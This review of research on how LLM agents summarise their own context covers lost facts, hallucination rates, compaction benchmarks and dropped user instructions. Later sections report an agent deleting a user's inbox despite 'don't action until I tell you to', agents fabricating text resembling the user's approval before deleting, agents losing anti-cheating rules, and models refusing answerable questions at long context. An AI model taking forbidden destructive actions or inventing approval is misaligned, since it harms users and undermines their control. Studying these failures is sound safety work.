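Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested what a model does when it has lost most of its information. They gave 2,000 made-up drug measurements, such as how strongly compound DRG-0042 binds to target TGT-017, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then condensed the 111,000 characters into about 3,000. When they asked it for 20 of the measurements at random, it gave 8 correctly and said that it didn't have the other 12 instead of inventing them.

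Twelve lost facts are too few to show that the model never invents an answer. A model that invented answers for a fifth of lost facts would still have about a 7% chance of inventing none across twelve. Zahn and Chana also ran this test on only one set of facts.

The eight correct answers are harder to explain than the twelve admissions. At their original length, only about 54 of the 2,000 facts would fit into 3,000 characters, so a random sample of 20 should include at most about one surviving fact. Shorter wording could raise that number, but probably not to eight. In another experiment in the paper, the same model got nothing right even with milder compression ratios of 5, 10 and 20 to 1. The 40% success rate therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

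The test made it easy for the model to say that information was missing. Each measurement was an arbitrary number, so the model had no reason to prefer one value to another. Each question named a compound and a target by code, and the codes either appeared in the summary or didn't. The model also had no earlier claim about the answer to defend.

When Zahn and Chana tested project decisions that differed from common practice, the model silently went back to the usual choice once a summary had dropped the decision. A missing invoice is a less clear-cut case. If the context still holds six invoices from the same supplier, all for about $380, then $380 is a plausible guess for the missing one, and the model may be less likely to report that it doesn't know the amount.

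### Does a longer context bring more invention?

Researchers can measure invention directly by asking about something that isn't in the text, so that any specific answer is made up. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) did this with 35 open models available in late 2025, asking about nonexistent people and things and about details that the documents left out. The table gives each model's lowest rate of invented answers across four settings for output randomness.

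| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |

Roig tested 26 models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and 19 of them invented answers more often at the longer length. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens invented answers more often than they did at 32,000. The median increase was about 10 percentage points, and the increases ranged from less than 1 point for a small Qwen model to 62 for GLM 4.6. All 11 had rates of at least 10% at that length, but GLM 4.5, the best model at the shorter lengths, wasn't tested at 200,000.

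A model's skill at finding facts is a poor predictor of whether it will invent them. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both found about nine in ten of the facts in a document. When asked for facts the document didn't contain, GLM 4.5 Air invented an answer 3.4% of the time and Llama 49.5%.

The sharp rise in GLM 4.6's invented answers at longer context lengths looks solid, but the direction of change in Qwen3 Next is uncertain. An earlier study using the same method, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), also found that GLM 4.6's rate of invented answers rose sharply, from 10.2% at 32,000 tokens to 78.6% at 200,000. But in that study Qwen3 Next's rate fell from 40.9% to 15.2% over the same range, whereas Roig's later figures show a small rise.

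### Declining to answer when the fact is there

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found a very different pattern in five models, including some newer ones. Eliav gave them between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of a program-generated reference book about 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so they couldn't have learned the answers in training. Some questions asked for a fact that the book didn't contain, and none of the 5,760 answers to those questions contained anything invented.

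Other questions included a wrong number. The user might say that a star is 500,000 kilometres wide and ask whether that is right, when the text gives 412,000. The models agreed with the false figure in at most 8.3% of cases under any condition, but they increasingly declined to answer.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 512,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70.4% | 89.6% | not tested |
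| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 12.5% | 36.2% | not tested |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 8.8% | 15.4% | not tested |

A model that refused every question would also have a perfect record on absent facts, as Eliav points out. But refusals can't fully explain the models' perfect records, because in short contexts they answered most questions and still invented nothing. Gemini 3.5 Flash did the same even at 128,000 tokens, where it refused only 4.2% of the questions with a wrong number. Haiku's perfect record at that length is much weaker evidence that it can tell when a fact is absent.

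A model may refuse to answer even when it can find the facts. At 64,000 tokens, Haiku answered at least 98% of direct questions correctly, yet it declined 70.4% of questions that contained a wrong number. A mismatch between the question and the text seems to cause refusals, and to do so more often when the text is long.

It isn't clear why Roig found many invented answers and Eliav found none. Three of Eliav's models were commercial models that Roig didn't test, but Eliav's two Qwen models also invented nothing, while Qwen models in Roig's study often did. The difference could come from newer training or from the questions, since Roig also asked about things that appeared nowhere in the text. Running both sets of questions on the same models would settle it.

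### Longer conversations

Models don't always invent more as a conversation gets longer. *HalluHard* (2026) reports that hallucination rose in later turns when models had to cite sources for their answers, but fell in coding tasks. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in the first turn reappeared in later turns, so some of the later errors were repeats.

*KnowMT-Bench* (2025) compares answers to single questions with answers given in a conversation. In conversations, 12 of 13 models used more tokens for each correct fact. For 10 models, false statements also became sparser, so their answers had mostly become wordier.

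### Omission, contradiction and invention in one model

Eliav's direct questions allow a rough comparison of all three failures in Claude Sonnet 5. Up to 64,000 tokens, the model answered nearly all the questions correctly. At 512,000 tokens, with the text laid out under headings and bullet points, it got 40 of 60 right. About 15 of the 20 failures were omissions, in which it replied that it had insufficient information, and the other 5 or so were contradictions of the text. It still invented nothing about facts absent from the text.

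The layout also mattered. Sonnet 5 got 52 of 60 right at the same length when the text had no formatting marks. The questions didn't depend on each other, so the test leaves out the contradictions that build up when one wrong balance is used to calculate the next.

GLM 4.6 failed in the opposite way. At 200,000 tokens, it still found 58% of the facts that were in the documents, but it invented answers to 70% of the questions the documents didn't answer. Testing a model for a long job therefore requires both kinds of question, at the context length the job will reach. A test with only unanswerable questions would favour a model that refuses everything, while most of GLM 4.6's failures would be missed if every question had an answer in the text.

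## Can an agent carry on from a summary of its own work?

An agent can usually carry on from a summary if the results of its work are in files and it has time to look things up again. An agent whose findings exist only in its context does much worse. In a 2026 benchmark that cut the history to a tenth of its length, agents finished 86% of software repairs interrupted at a late stage, but only 35% of web searches interrupted at the same stage.

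Most coding agents now rely on compaction, the replacement of the history with a summary, to get past the end of their context window.

### From a full window to a fresh start

The scaffold counts the tokens in the context and starts a compaction when the count reaches a threshold. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold at 90 to 95% of the window. Some developers set it much lower, because accuracy starts to fall long before the window is full.

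The scaffold then has a model, usually the one doing the task, summarize the history. OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold, prompts the model for anything that would help continue the work, including what the agent has done, what it is doing now, which files it is changing, what comes next, the user's lasting requests and constraints, and important technical decisions with the reasons for them.

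Finally, the scaffold opens a new context with the summary in it. Scaffolds differ in what else they copy word for word. In Salle and colleagues' version of OpenCode, the new context contains the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue, so the user's original request is lost unless the summary includes it. Other scaffolds also copy the latest turns or the files the agent has open.

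Suppose the accounting agent writes a 5,000-token summary after month 26. The summary and the instructions take up 10,000 tokens of the new context, which leaves room for 25 more months. The second compaction, after month 51, condenses the first summary together with months 27 to 51. Anything missing from the first summary will also be missing from the second, unless the agent has looked it up again in between. OpenAI's coding agent Codex displays a warning that several compactions in one thread can make the model less accurate.

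Most scaffolds keep the full transcript on disk, so they could in principle write a new summary from the original text at every step. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Context Compaction Theory* that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes of writing. The agent would have to do this for every query, so scaffolds build each summary on the previous one instead.

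### Two histories, one summary

A summary that leaves things out can't answer every later question, however good the model that writes it. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give a short argument for this. If H is a history and C(H) its summary, then a summary that loses information must sometimes be the same for two different histories:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂.

Imagine two ledgers that are identical except in month 4, when the invoice is $380 in one and $410 in the other, and a refund later that month makes their closing balances equal. A summary that gives only closing balances would be the same for both, so an agent that has only that summary can't reliably give the right invoice amount in each case.

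Compaction can still be useful despite this argument, since the user may never ask about that invoice. But the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what the user will ask or what a later step will require.

Tirmazi and colleagues turn this into a measure of how long a summary has to be. They compare compaction to a standard problem in computer science, in which Alice knows some data and Bob has a question about it. Alice, who doesn't know the question, may send Bob one message, and he must answer from that message alone. The model that writes the summary corresponds to Alice, and the model that later reads it corresponds to Bob. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent. For any set of questions and any permitted error rate, the shortest adequate summary is exactly as long as the shortest adequate message, so decades of results about such messages also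 apply to summaries.

Some questions turn out to leave almost nothing to save. Suppose the user may later send a list of blacklisted firms and ask whether any of them is a supplier. The list could contain any firm, so the summary has to identify every supplier exactly. To pick out N suppliers from U possible firms takes at least

N × log₂(U / N) bits.

For 200 suppliers, each identified by a 40-bit code, even a perfect summary would take about 6,470 bits. The plain list of codes takes 8,000 bits, so the summary would be only about a fifth shorter.

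The proof also shows that, for some questions, a scaffold that writes new text can produce a shorter summary than any scaffold that only keeps selected parts of the old text. Suppose an agent must remember which of 16 possible suppliers the firm has paid. It can write a row of 16 ticks and blanks, at one bit each. A method that can only keep or drop the suppliers' names, at four bits each, needs 64 bits in the worst case. For n suppliers, the first method needs n bits and the second needs up to n × log₂(n).

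These results cover a single compaction and an agent that has only the summary to work from. A second compaction can't recover what the first one lost, and it may lose more. But the accounting agent can often reopen the ledger, and the theory doesn't cover information recovered that way.

### Fifteen thousand web addresses

The theory gives the shortest summary that could work, but it doesn't predict what a language model will write. To compare the two, Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and had Anthropic's compaction service condense it. They explained in the prompt that the only later questions would be whether a given address was in the set, and they allowed any form of summary.

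They then asked 200 such questions, half of them about addresses in the set. In three trials, the model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% wrong, no better than guessing. With all 15,000 addresses still in its context, it got 2% wrong, so the compaction caused nearly all the errors.

The summaries were about 1,800 characters long, or roughly one bit for each address, and described the addresses in general terms, as a mixture of well-known sites, phishing pages and Canadian hockey. A Bloom filter of the same size, a data structure that records which items belong to a set, would have got about a third of the answers wrong. The prompt set no limit on length, so the model could have kept many of the addresses word for word.

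This result comes from one service and one model, and the data was unusually hard to summarize because random web addresses have no general meaning for a summary to keep. Account numbers and invoice amounts are much the same, though, and nobody can look one up from a summary that describes them only in general terms.

### Starting again with a tenth of the history

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could still finish a task after another model had condensed its history. They used 79 BrowseComp questions that take long web searches to answer, 96 faults in real software projects from SWE-bench, and 25 office tasks from a private collection. They kept a task only if the agent had solved it in all three attempts with its full history.

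For each task, they took one successful run and cut it 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. Twelve models each summarized everything before the cut at a tenth of its length. The original task and the system prompt stayed intact and didn't count towards the tenth. Models often miss a requested length, so software sent the drafts back for adjustment up to 30 times. 87% of the summaries came within 3% of the target.

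A fixed agent then took over, running on Claude Opus 4.8 for the search and software tasks and GPT-5.5 Codex for the office tasks. It received the task, the summary and any files as they stood at the cut. It could take as many actions as the original run had used after the cut, so if the original took 40 actions and was cut after 10, the agent had 30. It made three attempts with each summary.

| Model that wrote the summary | Web search | Software | Office tasks | All tasks |
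| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0% | 81.2% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0% | 75.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6% | 79.2% | 32.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9% | 76.0% | 20.0% | 59.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6% | 67.7% | 8.0% | 46.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 43.2% | 74.2% | 32.0% | 56.7% |

The difference between the best and worst models is larger than chance would explain, but the ranking of the top models is uncertain. The office column is especially imprecise because it covers only 25 tasks.

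The gap between 100% and the 56.7% average can't all be attributed to compaction. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time still has about an even chance of solving it three times in a row, so some tasks in the benchmark have a true success rate below 100%. The action limit matters even more, because runs of the same task vary in length, and an agent with its full history would also sometimes need more actions than the original run took. Chen and colleagues don't report results for agents that kept their full history under the same limit, so we don't know how much of the 43-point loss compaction caused. Comparisons between the twelve models don't have this problem, since they all faced the same limit.

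### Where the progress is stored

Cutting the history later made the searches harder to finish and the software repairs easier. To find out why, Chen and colleagues also ran the agent without the history or a summary.

| What the agent had | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search: task only | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search: task and summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
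| Software: task and untouched project | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Software: task and partly edited project | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Software: task, partly edited project and summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

Some of a coding agent's progress is saved in the files it has edited. At the latest cut, an agent with no memory of the earlier work solved 71.9% of the tasks when given the edited files, and 15.6% when given the original files and allowed the same few actions. Adding the summary to the edited files raised the success rate by another 14 percentage points. At the earliest cut, when only 30% of the projects contained any edits, the summary made no improvement. It averaged only about 230 tokens at that point, which left little room for useful information.

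The 86.1% makes the result look a little better than it is, though, because in many cases the repair must have been almost done. By the latest cut, 88% of the projects contained an edit, and 41% of the successful runs finished within two actions.

When an agent searches the web, the candidates it has found, the ones it has ruled out and the leads it hasn't followed exist only in its context. The table shows that summaries of searches added 26 or 27 points at every cut. The success rate fell at later cuts, but by about as much without a summary as with one. Having fewer actions left may explain part of the fall, but not all of it, because among searches cut at the same point, the number of remaining actions had no significant link with success. Chen and colleagues think the main reason is that a search builds up findings that exist only in the context, so a later summary has more to carry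 over.

Among tasks of the same kind, longer histories were no harder to continue from than shorter ones, so length alone doesn't explain the difficulty either.

### Repeated work and premature answers

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol list what an agent would need to know at each cut, about 28 items per task, and check each summary against the list. The summaries kept 69% of the items, left out 25% and distorted 6%.

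Omissions from the summary tend to make the agent repeat work. Among failed runs, those whose summary lacked an important fact were 18 percentage points more likely to redo finished work. Over 90% of all failed runs ended because the agent ran out of actions, not because it gave a wrong answer.

In one search, the agent had to name a yacht that a seabird attacked in 2014. The right name, *Seeker 1*, had already appeared twice among its search results, surrounded by spam pages that gave a different name. Nine of the twelve summaries left out *Seeker 1*, and the other three listed it as part of the spam. The agent never searched for the name. It used its three remaining actions to look for the original article, which in some attempts it found just as the actions ran out.

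A distorted summary can instead make the agent stop too soon, especially if it presents a guess as a finding. Another question was about a school with a Latin name, formed in the 1990s when a girls' school and a boys' school merged. Just before the cut, the agent had found Emmanuel College in Australia, which fits the merger but has a Hebrew name. In the original run, the agent kept looking and found the right school, Veritas College in South Africa. One summary put Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified". The agent that received it checked briefly and gave the wrong answer on its second action.

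The figures for this second kind of failure are less clear. Of the failed runs that ended early, 57% had a summary that treated an open question as settled, compared with 46% of those that ran out of actions. Early endings were also rare. These comparisons include only failed runs, so they don't measure how many successful runs started from summaries with the same faults.

One case comes close to isolating the effect of wording. The agent had found an article that matched the rarest clue in a question but had eight authors instead of seven, so it moved on. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors. Three presented the article as ruled out and one only noted the mismatch. The agent found the right answer from all four, twice within six actions. The other eight summaries left open whether the article could still be correct. The agent succeeded from three of those, after at least 22 actions,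 and used up all 39 actions on the other five. A test that only counted the facts in each summary would have missed this difference.

Compaction can also help. One search had run for 145 rounds without finding a candidate, although the relevant article had appeared early in the results. While writing the summary, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the article and marked it as unconfirmed. The agent then checked it and answered correctly in three actions, compared with 49 in the original run.

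### Longer tasks with little loss

Salle and colleagues got much more encouraging results on tasks that last for hours. They used the same scaffold, OpenCode, for three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model.

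In the first test, the threshold for compaction ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about 5 times. At the highest, GPT-5.4 compacted twice per run and Claude Opus 4.6 less than once. The threshold made no measurable difference to either model's scores. If each compaction did serious damage, the scores should have been clearly lower at 160,000 tokens.

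GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000 tokens, did score lower on PaperBench when it compacted often. Its score was about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more and 0.38 at 160,000, where it compacted almost 28 times per run on average. Its ProgramBench score hardly changed. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compacted too rarely to provide much evidence.

They then compared five ways of compacting at the 160,000-token threshold. In the standard method, the agent summarised its own work. A second method also deleted old tool results along the way, which made little difference. The table gives PaperBench scores for the standard method and the other three.

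| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent summarises its own work | baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Same, with the full history saved to a file | no clear change | no clear change | 0.24 |
| Same, with earlier reasoning removed first | no clear change | 0.43 | no clear change |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | no clear change | 0.43 | 0.18 |

None of the alternatives clearly beat the standard method on any benchmark, and some made certain models much worse. Haiku's summaries worked for Opus, which comes from the same company, but not for either OpenAI model. A developer who wants to use a cheaper summariser therefore needs to test it with the model that will read the summaries.

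The evidence for "no measurable difference" is limited. The PaperBench results come from three papers with two runs each, so they could easily miss a moderate effect. The scores also exclude runs that produced no valid result, and they measure only the finished work, not whether the agent still followed the user's rules, some of which the summaries had dropped.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is that a PaperBench agent had ten hours, so if it forgot something after a compaction, it could spend a few minutes finding it again without lowering its score. In *CompAct-Bench* the same search could use up all the remaining actions. Agents tried to recover lost information in 95% of the failed runs where there was something to recover, so a higher action limit might have let many of them succeed.

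The second difference is that all three of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks give the agent a disk that keeps its work, along with a fixed goal. They call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" for these reasons. The late software repairs in *CompAct-Bench* share these features and have the highest success rates. Salle and colleagues also cite a compaction agent built on GPT-5 that scored 70.5 on a web-search benchmark with the material supplied in advance. It scored only 0.1 on a test in which each answer depends on nearly every line of the input, which is more than any summary can keep.

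The reduction of the history to a tenth probably matters less than it seems, because many real compactions cut more. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual reduction at 90 to 99%. *CompAct-Bench* differs more in how short its histories are. A tenth of a 5,000-token history is 500 tokens, while a fiftieth of a 160,000-token history is 3,200. A long history is also more likely to contain repeated file listings and failed attempts that the agent can do without.

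The GPT-5.3-Codex results show that time and files aren't always enough. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries and resume a task more easily, or that their developers may have trained them on more work that continues after a compaction. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Codex's scores declined in runs with about eight or more compactions, but some of those runs were long because the agent kept repeating the same checks. The comparison between thresholds is better evidence, since the researchers set the thresholds themselves.

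Giving the agents in *CompAct-Bench* two or three times as many actions would show how much of the gap the action limit causes. If the success rate on searches stayed low, the missing information would be the main problem.

### The same history, a different summary

Summaries may also leave out more as the history gets longer. Cim and colleagues had four open models summarise histories of different lengths. As the history grew from about 2,000 tokens to 98,000, the average summary grew only from 981 tokens to 3,015, so its share of the original length fell from 48% to 3%. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the models learned a typical length from the summaries in their training data.

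*CompAct-Bench* contains a similar result. In the office tasks, summaries of the longest histories were 12 to 14% of the original length whether the prompt asked for 20% or 80%.

Cim and colleagues also had each model summarise the same history ten times. The table shows how much the summaries varied in length (the standard deviation divided by the average) and how similar they were in content (1 means identical).

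| Model | Variation in length, 4,000-token history | Variation in length, 96,000 tokens | Similarity, 4,000 tokens | Similarity, 96,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20B | 25% | 43% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20% | 69% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 85% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 172% | 0.73 | 0.49 |

So two agents with the same history could carry on with quite different information. The histories tested were sequences of documents and questions or long conversations, where it isn't obvious what a later step will need. An agent in the middle of a repair has a clearer idea of what matters, so its summaries may vary less. The four models are also small or old by late-2026 standards.

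Their remedy is to divide the history into blocks of around 4,000 tokens, have the model summarise all the blocks at the same time, and join the results. When summarising a block, the model also sees everything before it, so it can follow what is happening. The summary's total length then grows with the number of blocks, and the developer can control it by changing the block size. However, a summary that is longer and steadier in length can still leave out the month 4 invoice.

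### Checking a summary against what the agent does next

When a summary is written, nobody can yet check whether it contains what the agent will need later. But if the agent continues for a few steps with its full history, its actions show what it needed. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this idea.

When the context reaches the threshold, Slipstream starts writing the summary while the agent keeps working from the full history. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken two to four more steps on average. A second model call, the judge, checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent used in those steps and whether it would lead to the same plan. The system repairs any missing or wrong part before the agent switches to the summary plus the new steps.

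In one software task, the agent had to remove certain function calls from one file and leave them in another. An ordinary summary turned this into an instruction to remove them everywhere, and the agent broke the program. With Slipstream, the judge can see that the agent left the second file alone and started testing when it worked from its full history.

The researchers compared Slipstream with ordinary compaction in the same agents, using two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B. Slipstream raised the success rate by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on SWE-bench and by 1.3 to 4.6 on BrowseComp. The largest gain was Qwen's on SWE-bench, from 22.0% to 30.8% with a threshold of 6,000 tokens. Runs were also 11 to 40% faster, because the agent no longer had to wait for the summary. When the researchers kept the parallel writing but dropped the check, runs were still faster but no more accurate,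 so the check must account for the gain in accuracy. Much smaller models also worked well as judges.

The thresholds for the software tasks were only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so the agents had to compact very often. Most developers would choose higher thresholds, although Anthropic recommends 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work. Agents that compact once every few hours would have less to gain.

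The method can catch only mistakes that matter soon. Of the errors the researchers traced, 97% in the searches first affected the agent's behaviour on the next step, and 88% in the software tasks did so within three steps. But these figures cover only errors that showed up in the run, and an agent can go for months without needing a particular invoice. If the agent is working on month 27 when the judge checks the summary, nothing in its next three steps will reveal that the invoice from month 4 is missing.

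### Training models to summarise and fold

Most of the models in these experiments wrote summaries because they were prompted to. Developers can also make summarising part of the training. In reinforcement learning, a model that compacts its context during a task is rewarded only if it can finish the task from its own summary, so training favours summaries that are useful later.

Salle and colleagues describe several systems of this kind. The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, with compaction as part of the task. ReSum fine-tunes a separate model to write the summaries and uses reinforcement learning to get the agent used to working from them. *CompactionRL* (2026) also combines reinforcement learning with compaction for agents on long tasks.

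In Context-Folding, the agent opens a branch for a limited piece of work, completes it there, and then folds the branch into a short summary, rather than waiting until the window is nearly full. According to Salle and colleagues, it outperformed methods based on ordinary summaries in tests of question answering and web search, but those tests did not include many-hour tasks like theirs. Their own comparison did not include any trained method, so it is unclear whether training would have helped GPT-5.3-Codex.

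Folding suits the accounts well because each month is a separate piece of work with a short result. If the agent folded each finished month into 300 tokens, a 200,000-token window could hold about 625 folded months and the month in progress, instead of 26 months in full.

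## Do a user's instructions survive summarising?

Summaries usually keep the goal of a task but often drop the user's rules about how to do it. In a sample of real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the requests for features and about 36% of the instructions about how to work. The agent then breaks a lost rule mainly when the rest of the task gives it a reason to.

A *standing instruction*, which some papers call a side constraint, is a user's rule about how to do the work that stays in force until the user changes it. Suppose the firm's owner tells the accounting agent at the start not to email any supplier without approval. The agent can reconcile 26 months of accounts without that rule, so a summary written to help it continue may leave the rule out. The omission causes no harm until a supplier disputes an invoice, when the agent may email the supplier without approval.

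A missing balance is easier to recover than the rule, because the gap becomes apparent when the agent needs the figure, and the agent can reopen the ledger to find it. The rule was only in the owner's message, and nothing in the remaining work shows that it is missing.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. Her instruction, which she later posted on X, ended "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that it deleted the whole inbox. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

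Yue wrote that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. She wasn't sure her diagnosis was complete. Before the incident she had deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and she thought she might have missed one.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. The user asked for suggestions and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent's delete tool had no approval step. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced it with a summary, using OpenClaw's summary prompt. A scripted user then sent a message such as "Keep going", which gave no permission to delete anything.

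The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards. The 100 sessions came from 20 histories, each continued with five different phrases, so the result before compaction is based on only 20 runs. Only 5 of the 20 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that started from a summary without the rule (37%), compared with 2 of the other 25 (8%). One summary changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten.

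In a second set of sessions, the user restated the rule in the first message after the same summaries, and deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent hallucinated text resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. A summary that describes the job as deleting emails may encourage deletion even when the user restates the rule, but the experiment didn't test this. It also had no sessions that continued past 100,000 tokens with the full history, so some of the increase could come from the longer run.

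### Fifteen rules in long histories

Wang and colleagues measured the loss more systematically, using 15 rules of five types: what the agent may do, what information it may reveal, how it should reach an answer, which of several valid options it should prefer, and how the output should look. They inserted each rule into 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens from each of three settings (chat, tool use, and web research), which gave 750 cases per setting. The rule appeared in the first user message and began "For the rest of this session", unless the experiment varied its position.

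After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still stated the rule. Its verdicts matched a person's on all 50 summaries that both judged. The table shows how often the summaries kept the rule.

| Method | Tools | Research | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
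| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 17% is the plain average of these 24 results, and it describes none of the methods well. The six methods that don't use GPT-5.4-mini average 6%, and two of those don't write summaries. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model in the table, averages 50%, although its histories were longer, at 220,000 tokens. Most of the summarisers were small open-weight models, so the overall average is a poor guide to what a leading model would keep.

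The summarising prompt can matter as much as the model. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences, while Anthropic's is a general request for anything that would help the work continue. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept nearly every rule in the research histories but almost none in the chats. The researchers made each 100,000-token chat by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could easily treat a rule from the first conversation as out of date by the last.

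The summaries were also very short. They reduced 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average, to around 550 tokens, which left little room for a rule alongside everything else.

The researchers also tested 126 rules that people had written in real software requests on GitHub, using the histories of agents that had worked on those requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of these rules. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, a higher share than with the inserted rules, because agents sometimes repeated a rule while they worked.

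### Where the rule stands, and how long the history is

Fewer rules are lost when the history being summarised is shorter. In the tool-use setting, about 90% of rules survived with a history of 10,000 tokens. The summary stayed about the same length however long the history was, so a longer history left less room for each item. Compacting earlier might help, but it also means compacting more often, and Wang and colleagues measured only one compaction at a time.

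Rules near the end survived better than rules at the start. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt in the tool-use setting.

| Position of the rule | 50,000-token history | 100,000-token history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle user message | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

The request to summarise comes at the end of the history. Halving the history brings an early rule much closer to that request but barely changes the distance for a late rule, which fits the pattern in the table. Users usually give their rules at the start, where they are least likely to survive a summary.

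Stronger wording helped somewhat. With Anthropic's prompt, introducing a rule as "an important constraint" raised gpt-oss-120b's retention from 9% to 22%. Repeating a rule in several messages also helped, but most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions.

### Do stronger models keep more?

Salle and colleagues looked for lost rules in the long software runs they had used to compare task scores. In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds a program under three rules against cheating, given in the opening message: it must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

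On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The losses build up because each summary is based on the one before it. The number of rules lost also varied a great deal between models.

| Model | Summaries missing at least one rule | Summaries missing all three | Average number missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 0% | 0.51 |
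| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 25% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 80% | 2.73 |

Part of the rise from the first summary to the tenth is probably due to a change in the mix of models. The GPT models compacted more often than Claude, so they produced a larger share of the late summaries, and they had dropped more than one rule on average from the start.

To compare this with ordinary use, the researchers identified 269 requirements that were in force before a compaction in 44 coding sessions between real users and agents. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the feature requests, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change. A second judge, from another company, put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, but also found that feature requests survived best.

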